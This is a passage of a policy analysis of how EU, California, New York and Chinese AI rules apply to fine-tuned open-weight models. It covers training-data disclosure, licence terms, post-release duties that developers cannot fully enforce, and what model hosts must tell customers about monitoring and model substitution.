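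California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, matters more to this company than SB 53. It requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training data, and it counts fine-tuning as development. The wording refers to data the developer used, so the company can probably describe only its own insurance examples. Its customers would then learn about 200 million tokens of training data but not the other 40 trillion.

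The strictest Chinese rules for this company may be in the licence. *China is rewriting the rules of open-source software* (Tong, 2026) warns that Chinese open-source licences carry conditions that Western users may not expect. If the licence requires a share of hosting revenue, the company owes the money wherever its customers live. The company should also keep the licence, the hash of the original file and a record of its changes, because no public register will show which version it started from.

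### Duties that developers can't fully meet

Some of these rules assume that a developer keeps control of its model. The Code of Practice ends the duty to protect the weights once they are public, but other duties continue even though the developer can no longer fully carry them out.

| Duty | What the developer can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model after release (EU Code) | Watch its own service; collect public reports | See how people use private copies |
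| Report serious incidents (EU and California) | Report the incidents it hears about | Find out about the others |
| Withdraw a model if the AI Office orders it (EU) | Remove the official download | Recall existing copies |
| Mark output as AI-generated (EU and China) | Build a mark into the model or its software | Stop users from removing it |
| Revoke a licence within 96 hours if a licensee disables marking (California) | End the contract, if the licence allows it | Make the licensee delete the weights |

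The California duty comes from a law on images, video and sound made by systems with more than a million monthly users. The duty is hard to meet under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which doesn't let the developer cancel it merely because someone has removed a watermark. From January 2027 the state will also forbid download hubs from knowingly offering such systems if they don't mark their output. This rule is more practical because a hub can check what it distributes, though it doesn't affect copies people already have.

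Lawmakers could make up for gaps in the other duties by requiring more before release, such as testing models without their safeguards. The Code already lists staged access as a possible precaution.

### What hosts have to disclose

The AI Act's model rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Framework 3.0 don't specifically require a host to tell customers how it monitors them or whether it has replaced the model they paid for. In the EU, a host that runs someone else's model unchanged generally doesn't count as its provider. Compressing the weights doesn't make the host a provider, because compression takes almost no computing power compared with training.

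European data-protection law comes closest to a rule on monitoring. Companies that store personal data must explain why and for how long, so a host that stores requests to check for abuse must disclose that it does. It doesn't have to publish its classifier's error rate or the number of accounts it suspends. In China, hosts report illegal use to the authorities, but customers don't learn about monitoring mistakes from these reports.

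Selling a cheap model under the name of an expensive one may still break a contract or the ordinary rules against misleading customers, in Europe as well as in California. But the customer has to notice the substitution and prove it, and a failed endpoint audit doesn't reveal the cause. A rule requiring hosts to publish their settings would make such cases much easier to prove and be only a small burden on an honest host.
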